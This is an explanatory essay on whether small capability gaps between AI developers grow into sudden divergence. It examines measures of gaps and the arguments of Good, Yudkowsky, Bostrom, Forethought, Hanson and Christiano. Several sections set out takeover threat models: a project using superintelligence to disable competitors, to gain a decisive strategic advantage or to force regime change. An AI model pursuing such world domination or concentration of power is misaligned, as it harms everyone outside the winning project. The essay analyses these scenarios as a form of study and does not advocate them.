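# Do small capability gaps between AI systems compound into sudden divergence?

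## What it means for a capability gap to grow

A capability gap is a difference in ability between two AI systems. One of the companies that build large AI models usually has the most capable system, and the others trail it by some months or by some number of points on a test. People who study AI disagree about how such gaps change over time. Some expect a gap to stay roughly in proportion to whatever produced it, such as a slightly better training method or slightly better data. Others expect a small gap to grow into a large one, because a developer with a better system can use it to improve faster, or because new abilities arrive abruptly once a model passes some level. The answer affects whether one company or country could gain abilities that no rival can match, and how much warning the others would have.

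If every developer improves twice as quickly, the gaps between them may grow, shrink or stay the same. People also disagree partly because they measure gaps in different units. A gap can be measured as a difference in scores, a time lag (how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level) or a ratio of resources, and for the same two developers one measure can grow while another shrinks.

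### Pretraining, loss and reinforcement learning

A language model starts out as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with random values. In pretraining, the developer has it process a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model learns things like grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone programming them in.

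Loss measures how badly the prediction goes. If the model gave the correct token a probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$, which is zero for a fully confident correct guess and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The loss is the average penalty over a text of $N$ tokens that the developer kept out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$L$ is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of $L$ and can be thought of as the number of equally likely options the model is still choosing between. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's record of model losses, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms,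 perplexity fell from about 2.7 options per token to about 2.1, which looks like very little for so large a change in what the models could do.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts (by running its code against tests, for example) and adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Pretraining loss does not reflect what the model learns at this stage.

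Loss can miss large differences in ability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports figures from Kaplan's post that put OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at practically the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 at 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, 12 points below o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Comparing loss across companies is harder still, since they evaluate on different datasets and split text into tokens differently.

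### What a scaling law predicts

Within one method, loss falls in a regular way as the developer spends more. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predicts loss from computing power (usually just "compute"), model size and amount of data. With compute $C$ alone, the simplest version is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, to use an illustrative value, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the remaining distance to the floor, and the next factor of ten would remove about 11% of what was left. This is why people in the field count compute in multiples.

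If two developers use the same method and one always has twice the other's compute, the difference in their losses still shrinks every year, because both are approaching the same floor. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor lies, but expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability near it. The gap in ability could therefore stay constant, or even widen, while the gap in loss narrows.

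### Putting models on one scale

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring, get closer to what people mean by ability, but each covers a narrow range. On a very hard one, two early models of quite different strength both score zero. On a very easy one, two strong models both score nearly 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, gets round this by stitching 41 benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on one equation:

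$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ a slope (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

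A benchmark's slope greatly affects how large a gap looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same difference in capability therefore appears as a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

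The index smooths out that sort of accident, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of gaps. First, it reduces ability to one number, though developers specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. Second, the spacing between models depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Other curves would fit about as well and would change the spacing somewhat, but the order of the models would stay mostly the same.

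This is a reason to prefer the time lag as the main measure. Measuring a lag only requires judging when the follower caught up, and any scale that ranks the systems correctly is enough for that. Converting between months and points is less reliable. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

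### Effective compute and three pairs of developers

The ratio also needs a common unit, because a developer can get ahead by buying more chips or by using the same chips better. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the methods that use it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) defines it so that if new methods halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance each year, effective compute doubles every year, even if nobody buys more chips.

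Estimates of that rate vary. For pretraining methods, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a doubling every 8.4 months, with a range from 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues, working from benchmark scores, got a central estimate of about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1 to 50. They model capability as

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $b$ stands for the quality of the methods, and $k$ averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Under this equation a constant ratio of effective compute gives a constant difference in score. (These scores use the paper's original units, in which GPT-4 sits at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.)

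Suppose two developers both multiply their effective compute by ten every year, and the follower is four months behind. The leader has today what the follower will have in a third of a year, so the ratio between them is $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.15. If both speed up to a hundredfold a year and the lag stays at four months, the ratio rises to $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6, and the difference in score doubles.

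Two developers start level, and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows eightfold. After three years, the faster developer has 1,000 times its starting amount and the slower one has 512 times, a ratio of about 1.95. The slower developer takes 3.32 years to reach 1,000 times, about four months longer than the faster one, and this lag grows by roughly 1.3 months each year.

| Pair of developers | Ratio of effective compute | Difference in score | Time lag |
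|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow 10× a year, four months apart | 2.15 | 0.13 | 4 months, constant |
| Both grow 100× a year, four months apart | 4.6 | 0.26 | 4 months, constant |
| 10× against 8× a year, level start, after three years | 1.95 | 0.11 | about 4 months, lengthening |

Ranking these pairs by ratio or by score would make the hundredfold pair look the most worrying, even though neither developer in it is gaining on the other. The only pair in which one developer is pulling away would rank last.

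The growth rates are round numbers, but plausible. Ho and colleagues found that the best available score rose by 0.55 units a year, which with their average $k$ corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. Using the separate values of $k$ for the three Llama families gives annual growth of between about 16-fold and nearly 100-fold.

A shared acceleration has also happened in practice. In the same data, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. A follower that stayed four months behind would have trailed by 0.12 units before the change and 0.23 after it. A chart of score differences from those years could easily make leaders appear to be pulling away even if followers were no further behind in time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and attributed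 it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many developers adopted these models quickly.

### Why a lag can hold while everything accelerates

Let $A(t)$ be the leader's effective compute at time $t$. A follower on the same path, $\ell$ months behind, has $A(t-\ell)$. The ratio $A(t)/A(t-\ell)$ depends on how steep the path has been over the last $\ell$ months, but the lag is $\ell$ months whatever the shape of the path.

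The time lag between two developers can stay constant even when progress is self-reinforcing. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research, so that a developer's rate of improvement depends on the level it has already reached, $dA/dt = f(A)$. If the same $f$ holds for both developers, the follower traces the leader's curve a fixed time later, because it gets the same boost at each level.

In an extreme case, the path is hyperbolic, $A(t) = 1/(T-t)$, and reaches infinity at a finite date $T$. No real process does this, but it is the usual picture of runaway growth. If the follower stays four months behind throughout, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1.33 when the leader is a year away from $T$ and 5 when the leader is one month away, and it grows without limit as the leader approaches $T$.

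The lag between developers determines how long the world would have to live with a system that only one of them has. In a contest at a single moment, such as an attack on computer networks, the ratio of capabilities could matter much more, and a four-month lead might decide the outcome if capabilities are growing fast enough. Divergence can mean that either the lag or the ratio grows, and it is sudden if this happens within about one generation of models. Anyone who predicts sudden divergence has to specify which one they mean.

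The trigger for an acceleration also matters. In the hundredfold example, each developer speeds up when it reaches a certain level, so the leader speeds up first. If instead somebody publishes a new method and everyone adopts it in the same month, the ratio at that moment is still 2.15, but both developers now grow a hundredfold a year. The follower then covers a factor of 2.15 in only two months, so the lag halves.

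For the lag to widen, the two developers have to be on different paths. The leader's path may be better, for instance because it uses a training method whose advantage increases with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that some methods are like this. At very small scale, all the innovations it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.9 compared with LSTMs, an older network design. The savings were much larger at the scale of 2023 models, and most of them (72% on a logarithmic scale) came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer that had stayed with LSTMs would have fallen further behind the more it spent. No developer had to stay with them, because Google had published the transformer in 2017.

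A gap can also grow because the follower loses access to chips, data, or the leader's own work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the Americans closely. Observed lags already reflect any help the follower gets from the leader.

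### Four patterns in the data

A chart of each developer's effective compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows the gap in two ways. The horizontal distance between two developers' curves is the lag, and the vertical distance represents the ratio of their effective compute.

If the gap is shrinking, the horizontal distance between the curves shrinks. For example, the follower might match three successive models from the leader after nine, six and then four months. Benchmarks near their ceiling can produce this pattern even when the gap isn't shrinking, because two models that both score 97% look equal whatever their real difference. A loss near its floor can have the same effect. If the gap is constant, the horizontal distance stays the same, while the vertical distance rises and falls with the speed of progress that both developers share.

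A gap compounds when being ahead itself raises the leader's rate of improvement relative to the follower's. Two straight lines can fan out without compounding, as they do for the tenfold and eightfold developers. Those lines diverge because the growth rates differed from the first day, and the lag lengthens by the same 1.3 months every year. A compounding lag would lengthen by more each year. At 50% a year, for example, four months would become six, then nine, then more than thirteen. Feedback from a developer's own level of ability, as in the hyperbolic case, is enough to make the ratio compound. For the lag to compound, arriving first has to change the conditions for whoever arrives second, perhaps because the leader has by then taken the customers, the researchers or the chips.

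A threshold is a level of some underlying quantity at which a small further change produces a large change in ability. In the data, one developer's results would change little for a long time and then jump, while its loss or compute changed only gradually. Pachocki's account of mathematics fits this pattern, since results came in quick succession once OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Two developers just either side of such a threshold would look far apart in mathematics and nearly level in most other areas. But the follower is improving too, so if nothing else changes, it crosses the same threshold after the usual lag, and the gap closes again after lasting about as long as that lag. A gap that opens suddenly and stays open needs a further cause, such as a leader using the new ability to speed up its own research in a way the follower could not repeat.

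Telling these patterns apart takes a lot of data. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated scores whether their method could detect a doubling in the pace of frontier progress. With moderate noise, it did so within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Estimates of the gap between two developers rely on far fewer models than estimates of the whole frontier, so false alarms are probably at least as common there. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 at 158, with a range of 155 to 166, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 152, with a range of 148 to 159.

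The lag also has a drawback, because we can't tell how far a follower is behind the leader's newest model until the follower matches it. Until then, the months since that model's release give a minimum, though unreleased models on either side can make the true lag larger or smaller.

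## Why a small lead might become a large one

Small leads might grow for two reasons, either of which could hold without the other. The first is feedback. A system that is good at AI research can help build a better system, which will in turn be better at AI research. The second is that abilities have thresholds, so a modest improvement occasionally lets a system do something it couldn't do before.

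Neither argument is enough to show that one developer will pull away, since a follower may get the same boost, or cross the same threshold, a few months later. Each also needs a reason why the gain would go to whoever is ahead.

### Good and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and people would soon be far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

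Good was writing about the gap between machines and people, and his argument doesn't include a second developer. Only a fast intelligence explosion could shut out a rival. No rival would have time to start its own if the first explosion took a week, but if it took ten years, a rival who built an ultraintelligent machine a year after the first would have the same explosion a year later.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what return an AI system would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If one neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next round, the reaction dies out when $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1.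 The Chicago reactor ran at $k = 1.0006$ and doubled its output every two minutes, which was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as the return from it.

Yudkowsky describes how AI progress would depend on the returns to reinvestment. If ability grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, improvement soon stalls. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it reinvests that gain, its total return rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, AI gradually speeds up growth, with each system contributing only a small share of the total. If $k$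 is well above 1 and the rounds are short, one system can keep improving by rewriting its own software and renting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He expects this last outcome, and his evidence comes largely from human evolution. If intelligence ran into steep diminishing returns, each improvement in our ancestors' brains should have taken much longer than the one before, and he argues that the fossil record doesn't show this slowdown. The people who invented writing and science also couldn't use them to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could apply its discoveries directly to its own software.

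Yudkowsky also asks why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the rest if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. By contrast, our ancestors did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because practically none of their genetic improvements entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

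Whether the leader keeps the gain therefore depends on how much of it spreads to rivals. In what he calls a local takeoff, AI designs differ so much that an improvement to one system is useless to another, and the few leading projects publish little. If one of them finds a basic improvement in its algorithms, a seven-day lead becomes a large gap in capability, because growth is steepest towards the end. In a global takeoff, systems are similar enough to exchange improvements, inventors earn more by selling an improvement widely than by keeping it to themselves, and laggards catch up easily.

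He leans towards the local version, mainly because he expects the returns to be so large that little else matters. In his deliberately absurd example, if some trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. But he grants the economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent in this debate, that the benefits of sharing could outweigh this effect. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors could use each other's ideas.

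Only some of the conditions for a local takeoff now hold. Frontier companies keep much of their research secret, but their systems are nearly all transformers trained in broadly similar ways, so an idea that works for one company will often work for another. The case for a local takeoff therefore depends even more on very large, very fast returns.

### Bostrom on what a lead is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of rivals in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a "decisive strategic advantage", in his terms, if its technological and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. He describes progress with a schematic equation:

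$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ (optimisation power) is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ (recalcitrance) is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all of $O$. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, describes a crossover point, when much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, every gain in $I$ also raises $O$. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls.

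Bostrom uses past technology races to gauge roughly how far apart AI projects might be. According to the summary of his survey in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, a project with that lead would finish the transition before the next project starts it.

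A slower transition could still leave one winner. Bostrom imagines one that takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, in which the leader starts six months ahead. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is only at month six, three months short of its own crossover.

The ratio between the systems' abilities has grown, but the lag is still six months. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those six months, and Bostrom imagines it disabling its competitors.

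He also explains why the lag itself might lengthen. Followers normally benefit from imitating the leader, but he suggests they could lose this benefit if they fall too far behind, as racing cyclists lose the shelter of the riders in front. A distant follower may not understand the leader's methods, or may lack the systems needed to use them. The leader could also become better at keeping secrets, because an organisation made of AI systems has no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach. In both cases, being ahead reduces how much others can copy from the leader, which would make the lag compound.

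In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends 100 billion dollars would need to become about 100 times more productive. Larger AI budgets therefore make the required gain smaller than it looked in 2014.

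### Automated research on existing chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies the feedback argument to today's AI companies. Eth and Davidson imagine a system that can do all the work of AI research and development, from choosing questions to testing results. They hold the number of chips fixed and ask what software improvements alone could achieve. Software here means everything except hardware, including network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

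Soon after the first such system appeared, its developers could run enough copies to outnumber today's leading human AI researchers by orders of magnitude. The copies would find better software, which would reduce the computing power each copy needs or make it more capable, so the same chips would do more research.

Diminishing returns work against this loop, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Experiments also need chips, and training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson expect partial workarounds for these limits, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. A companion piece, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimates a roughly even chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration.

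The companion piece also explains why the leader should benefit most from a software explosion. Whoever had the most chips and the best starting algorithms would progress faster and reach more advanced abilities first. If the explosion were large enough, power could end up with a single company. In Bostrom's example, the follower makes the same progress as the leader six months later. In this case the leader also progresses faster, because a company with twice the chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at every level of ability.

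The advantage is weaker if progress also needs better chips. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. If the loop included chip production, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have some influence over who benefits. Forethought therefore expects power to be less concentrated when the loop involves more of the supply chain. A developer could run the whole loop on its own premises only in software.

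Davidson looked at the mathematics of leads in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies both grow exponentially at the same rate, and one is eight times the size of the other, it stays eight times the size. But suppose that growth itself speeds up as output rises:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

When growth is hyperbolic, the larger economy also grows faster in percentage terms, so its share of the total rises. The ratio between the two economies grows without limit, while the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose one AI developer starts with 10% more capability than another, and the follower's capability is on course to become infinite after ten years. After nine years, the leader has eleven times the follower's capability but is still only about eleven months ahead.

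Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of having to make them again. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that an intelligence explosion would make this much easier. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human will know the important secrets or be able to leak them, and that a country deeper into the explosion than its enemies would be much harder for them to hack. This argument depends on the AI systems keeping their owner's secrets, and on nobody stealing the systems themselves before the defences are good enough.

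AI 2027, a scenario that a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, illustrates the feedback argument with a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It focuses on AI that can speed up AI research and uses its newest systems internally. Early in the story, these systems make its algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would otherwise be. OpenBrain then progresses faster than its competitors, so its lead compounds in the strict sense, at least while that advantage lasts. Chinese spies later steal one of its models.

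In the list of lessons that accompanies AI 2027, a well-known scenario of runaway AI progress, China is still just a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches. But a few months matter more when research moves faster. If AI made research twenty times faster, a three-month lead would contain five years of progress at the old pace. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the scenario, compares the situation to the early nuclear age. Whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it at once, perhaps for a bloodless regime change, and whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent that.

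Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group behind the scenario called for slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040. Slower progress would make a few months' lead less valuable, even if nobody closed the gap.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The threshold argument usually begins with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has nearly all the same parts. Yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees still use simple tools such as sticks and stones. Someone who compared only the brains would probably not have guessed that the two species' achievements would differ so much. If AI systems are like this, a modest-looking improvement could let one developer's system do things that no rival system can do at all.

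Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence is a small addition to chimpanzee intelligence. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, and then needed another ninety to reach the level of modern humans, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. He thinks most of the gain over chimpanzees came from better algorithms rather than bigger brains, and that these algorithms let people handle ideas a chimpanzee cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so the whole process would probably have been much shorter if a bigger brain had been enough. Neanderthal brains may also have been larger than ours.

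Christiano replied to this comparison in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly favoured technological ability in them. Small changes might have made them much better at science, but those changes would not have helped them find food, raise young or get along with other chimpanzees. Humans outperform chimpanzees by a much smaller margin at the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

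Natural selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. An individual gains little from the knowledge it leaves to later generations, so selection only weakly favored an ability that would eventually let the species take over the planet. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to benefit individuals, the direction of selection could shift quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful abilities all along. If an easy change would make their systems much better at research, they will probably find it while the systems are still weak, and progress will then come in smaller steps.

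The reply greatly weakens any direct comparison between brain size and AI model size, but it is less convincing where developers train for one thing and want another. Pretraining, for example, rewards predicting text, and any ability to do research is a by-product. Christiano grants that abrupt shifts can happen within a single training run, but doubts that they happen to the field as a whole. Much therefore depends on whether developers can recognise a valuable ability while it is still weak and improve it gradually. They can do this with programming and mathematics, because they can score the results, but an ability that nobody thought to measure could still surprise them.

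### When knowledge starts to accumulate

Some researchers attribute the human advantage more to social learning than to individual brains. Humans learn from one another accurately enough that each generation can add to what the last one knew. Mathematical models of this process contain thresholds.

Magnus Enquist and colleagues described a threshold for whether a skill survives in a population in *One Cultural Parent Makes No Culture* (2010). Suppose that each young animal can learn a skill from $n$ older animals, and that each older animal with the skill passes it on with probability $p$. While the skill is rare, the number of skilled animals multiplies by about $np$ each generation, so the skill survives only if $np$ is greater than 1. With a single teacher, it dies out unless copying is perfect. With three teachers, it dies out at $p = 0.3$ but settles at about 44% of the population at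 $p = 0.4$.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how good people are at a skill, rather than whether they have it, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, $N$ people try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount $\alpha$, but their results vary, with a spread $\beta$, and now and then somebody does better than the person they copied. The average level of skill changes each generation by

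$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

In a group of 200 people with $\beta$ set to 1, the skill declines by about 0.12 every generation if $\alpha$ is 6.0, but improves by about 0.08 if $\alpha$ is 5.8, for as long as the conditions last. A difference of about 3% in copying losses therefore determines whether the group slowly forgets its technology or keeps improving it. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania lost several complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland, though other researchers dispute that explanation.

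Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland compared copying with invention in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-Up of Cumulative Culture* (2012). In their model, individuals could invent new traits, refine old ones or combine two into a third. Small increases in the accuracy of copying were enough for culture to start accumulating, while the rate of completely new inventions hardly mattered. A species could therefore develop a culture unlike any of its relatives' without being much more inventive.

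Language models start on the human side of this threshold, because they learn from the written record of human culture and their developers can copy them exactly. Yudkowsky considers whether the big gain is therefore already over, since going from no accumulation to a little might be worth more than going from a little to a lot. But he points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech had, even though it only made sharing more efficient. Humans may be barely across the threshold compared with AI systems that could pass complete skills to each other.

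A similar threshold could separate two developers whose AI systems do research in teams. If one developer's systems introduce errors faster than they correct them, their work eventually stalls. A rival's systems, slightly more reliable but with nearly the same test scores, could keep building on their own results indefinitely. This extrapolates far from models of human groups, but it is one way a small difference could decide who benefits from feedback first. The same models also give followers some reason for hope, because a developer that falls behind can usually learn from several rivals, whereas chimpanzees couldn't copy humans.

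### A new learning method from a small team

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a bolder threshold argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He believes there is a fairly simple way of learning, not yet discovered, that is far more powerful than the one behind today's language models. He cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such a method is possible. People whose brains differed little from those of their Stone Age ancestors worked out farming, calculus and spaceflight without examples to imitate.

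A system built on such a method might do little that anyone would pay for until it was close to human ability, because it would have to work everything out for itself. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, so even a weak one can produce a passable email. Byrnes guesses that going from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligent one might then take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He also expects training to need far fewer chips than today's largest models do. A small team could make that progress before anyone else realised there was a race, even if AI did none of the research.

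Byrnes's argument avoids part of Christiano's reply. Developers do optimise for usefulness, but if Byrnes is right, they can learn very little from it about how close a method of this kind is to working. Unlike the feedback argument, his argument implies that the gain goes to whoever has the idea, which could be a team far behind the current leaders.

New methods in AI have usually started out worse than the old ones and improved in public over several years. Byrnes has to explain why the one he expects would be different, and his explanation, the contrast with imitation, is plausible but untested. He also expected language models to stop short of superintelligence. Their major new results in mathematics since then make that less likely, and they raise the chance that a company's AI systems will find the better method before a small team does. In that case, a company already near the front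 would probably make the jump.

### What gaps should look like if these arguments are right

The feedback argument implies that the ratio between developers' capabilities should grow as AI does more of the research, and that the companies with the most chips should pull away from the others. This could happen gradually, and the ratio could grow even if the time lag between developers stayed the same.

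The lag between the leader and its rivals lengthens only if the leader has more resources at every stage, stops its discoveries from spreading, or acts against its rivals. The research organisation RAND describes two views of whether a country's lead in artificial general intelligence would last. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage wears away, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. On the other, the leader could entrench itself permanently. A lag that grew with each generation of models would be evidence for entrenchment, especially if the leader's internal systems were also moving further ahead of the ones it sold.

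If the threshold argument is right, a gap should open suddenly in one kind of ability while other measures barely move. The gap should close after roughly the usual lag if the followers are on the same path. Byrnes's version allows for a much larger jump, and neither spending nor test scores would give much warning, because the team responsible might be one that nobody is tracking. But a method that needs few chips and little research is also easy to copy once the main idea gets out. The team would keep its lead only if it reached superintelligence and used it before the idea got out.

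## Why leads might stay small

People who expect leads in AI to stay small point out that most inventions are small and that most soon reach the inventor's rivals. They often accept that AI will speed up AI research, and some expect the whole world to change very quickly, but they doubt that one developer would get most of the benefit.

### Hanson's case against a runaway project

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argues that tools often help to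 improve other tools, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Despite this large head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

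Robin Hanson thinks of intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which relies on many separate parts, so there is no single place to improve it. Innovators usually sell access to what they find, which pays for their next project and lets others build on the result. A project that kept its findings to itself would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he adds that citations to academic papers don't suggest that progress in any field comes from a few big advances.

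Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools fed back into his team's work too slowly. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output in its next round of improvement. Hanson didn't see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Half of Hanson's case has held up poorly. He expected human-level AI to be at least a century away and built from many separate parts, but a single training recipe now produces systems that write software, translate and prove theorems. The other half has held up better. The transformer was a very large single advance, but every developer got it because Google published it.

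Hanson also listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, including earlier wins that make later wins easier, quality that depends on a few crucial choices, and laws that stop competitors from sharing. The gap is smaller if information leaks, or if competitors use the same standards or need inputs from one another. The winner at the origin of life left no trace of any rival. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced less unequal outcomes mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

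### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

Paul Christiano's argument doesn't require ability to have many parts. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth.

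Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a cruder version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and have almost as big an impact, so someone will build and use it first. If it is worth spending some amount on a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform it, because the owner would make enormous profits in the meantime. By the time the powerful system arrives, its developer's rivals will already have the money, tools and military strength that earlier systems gave them.

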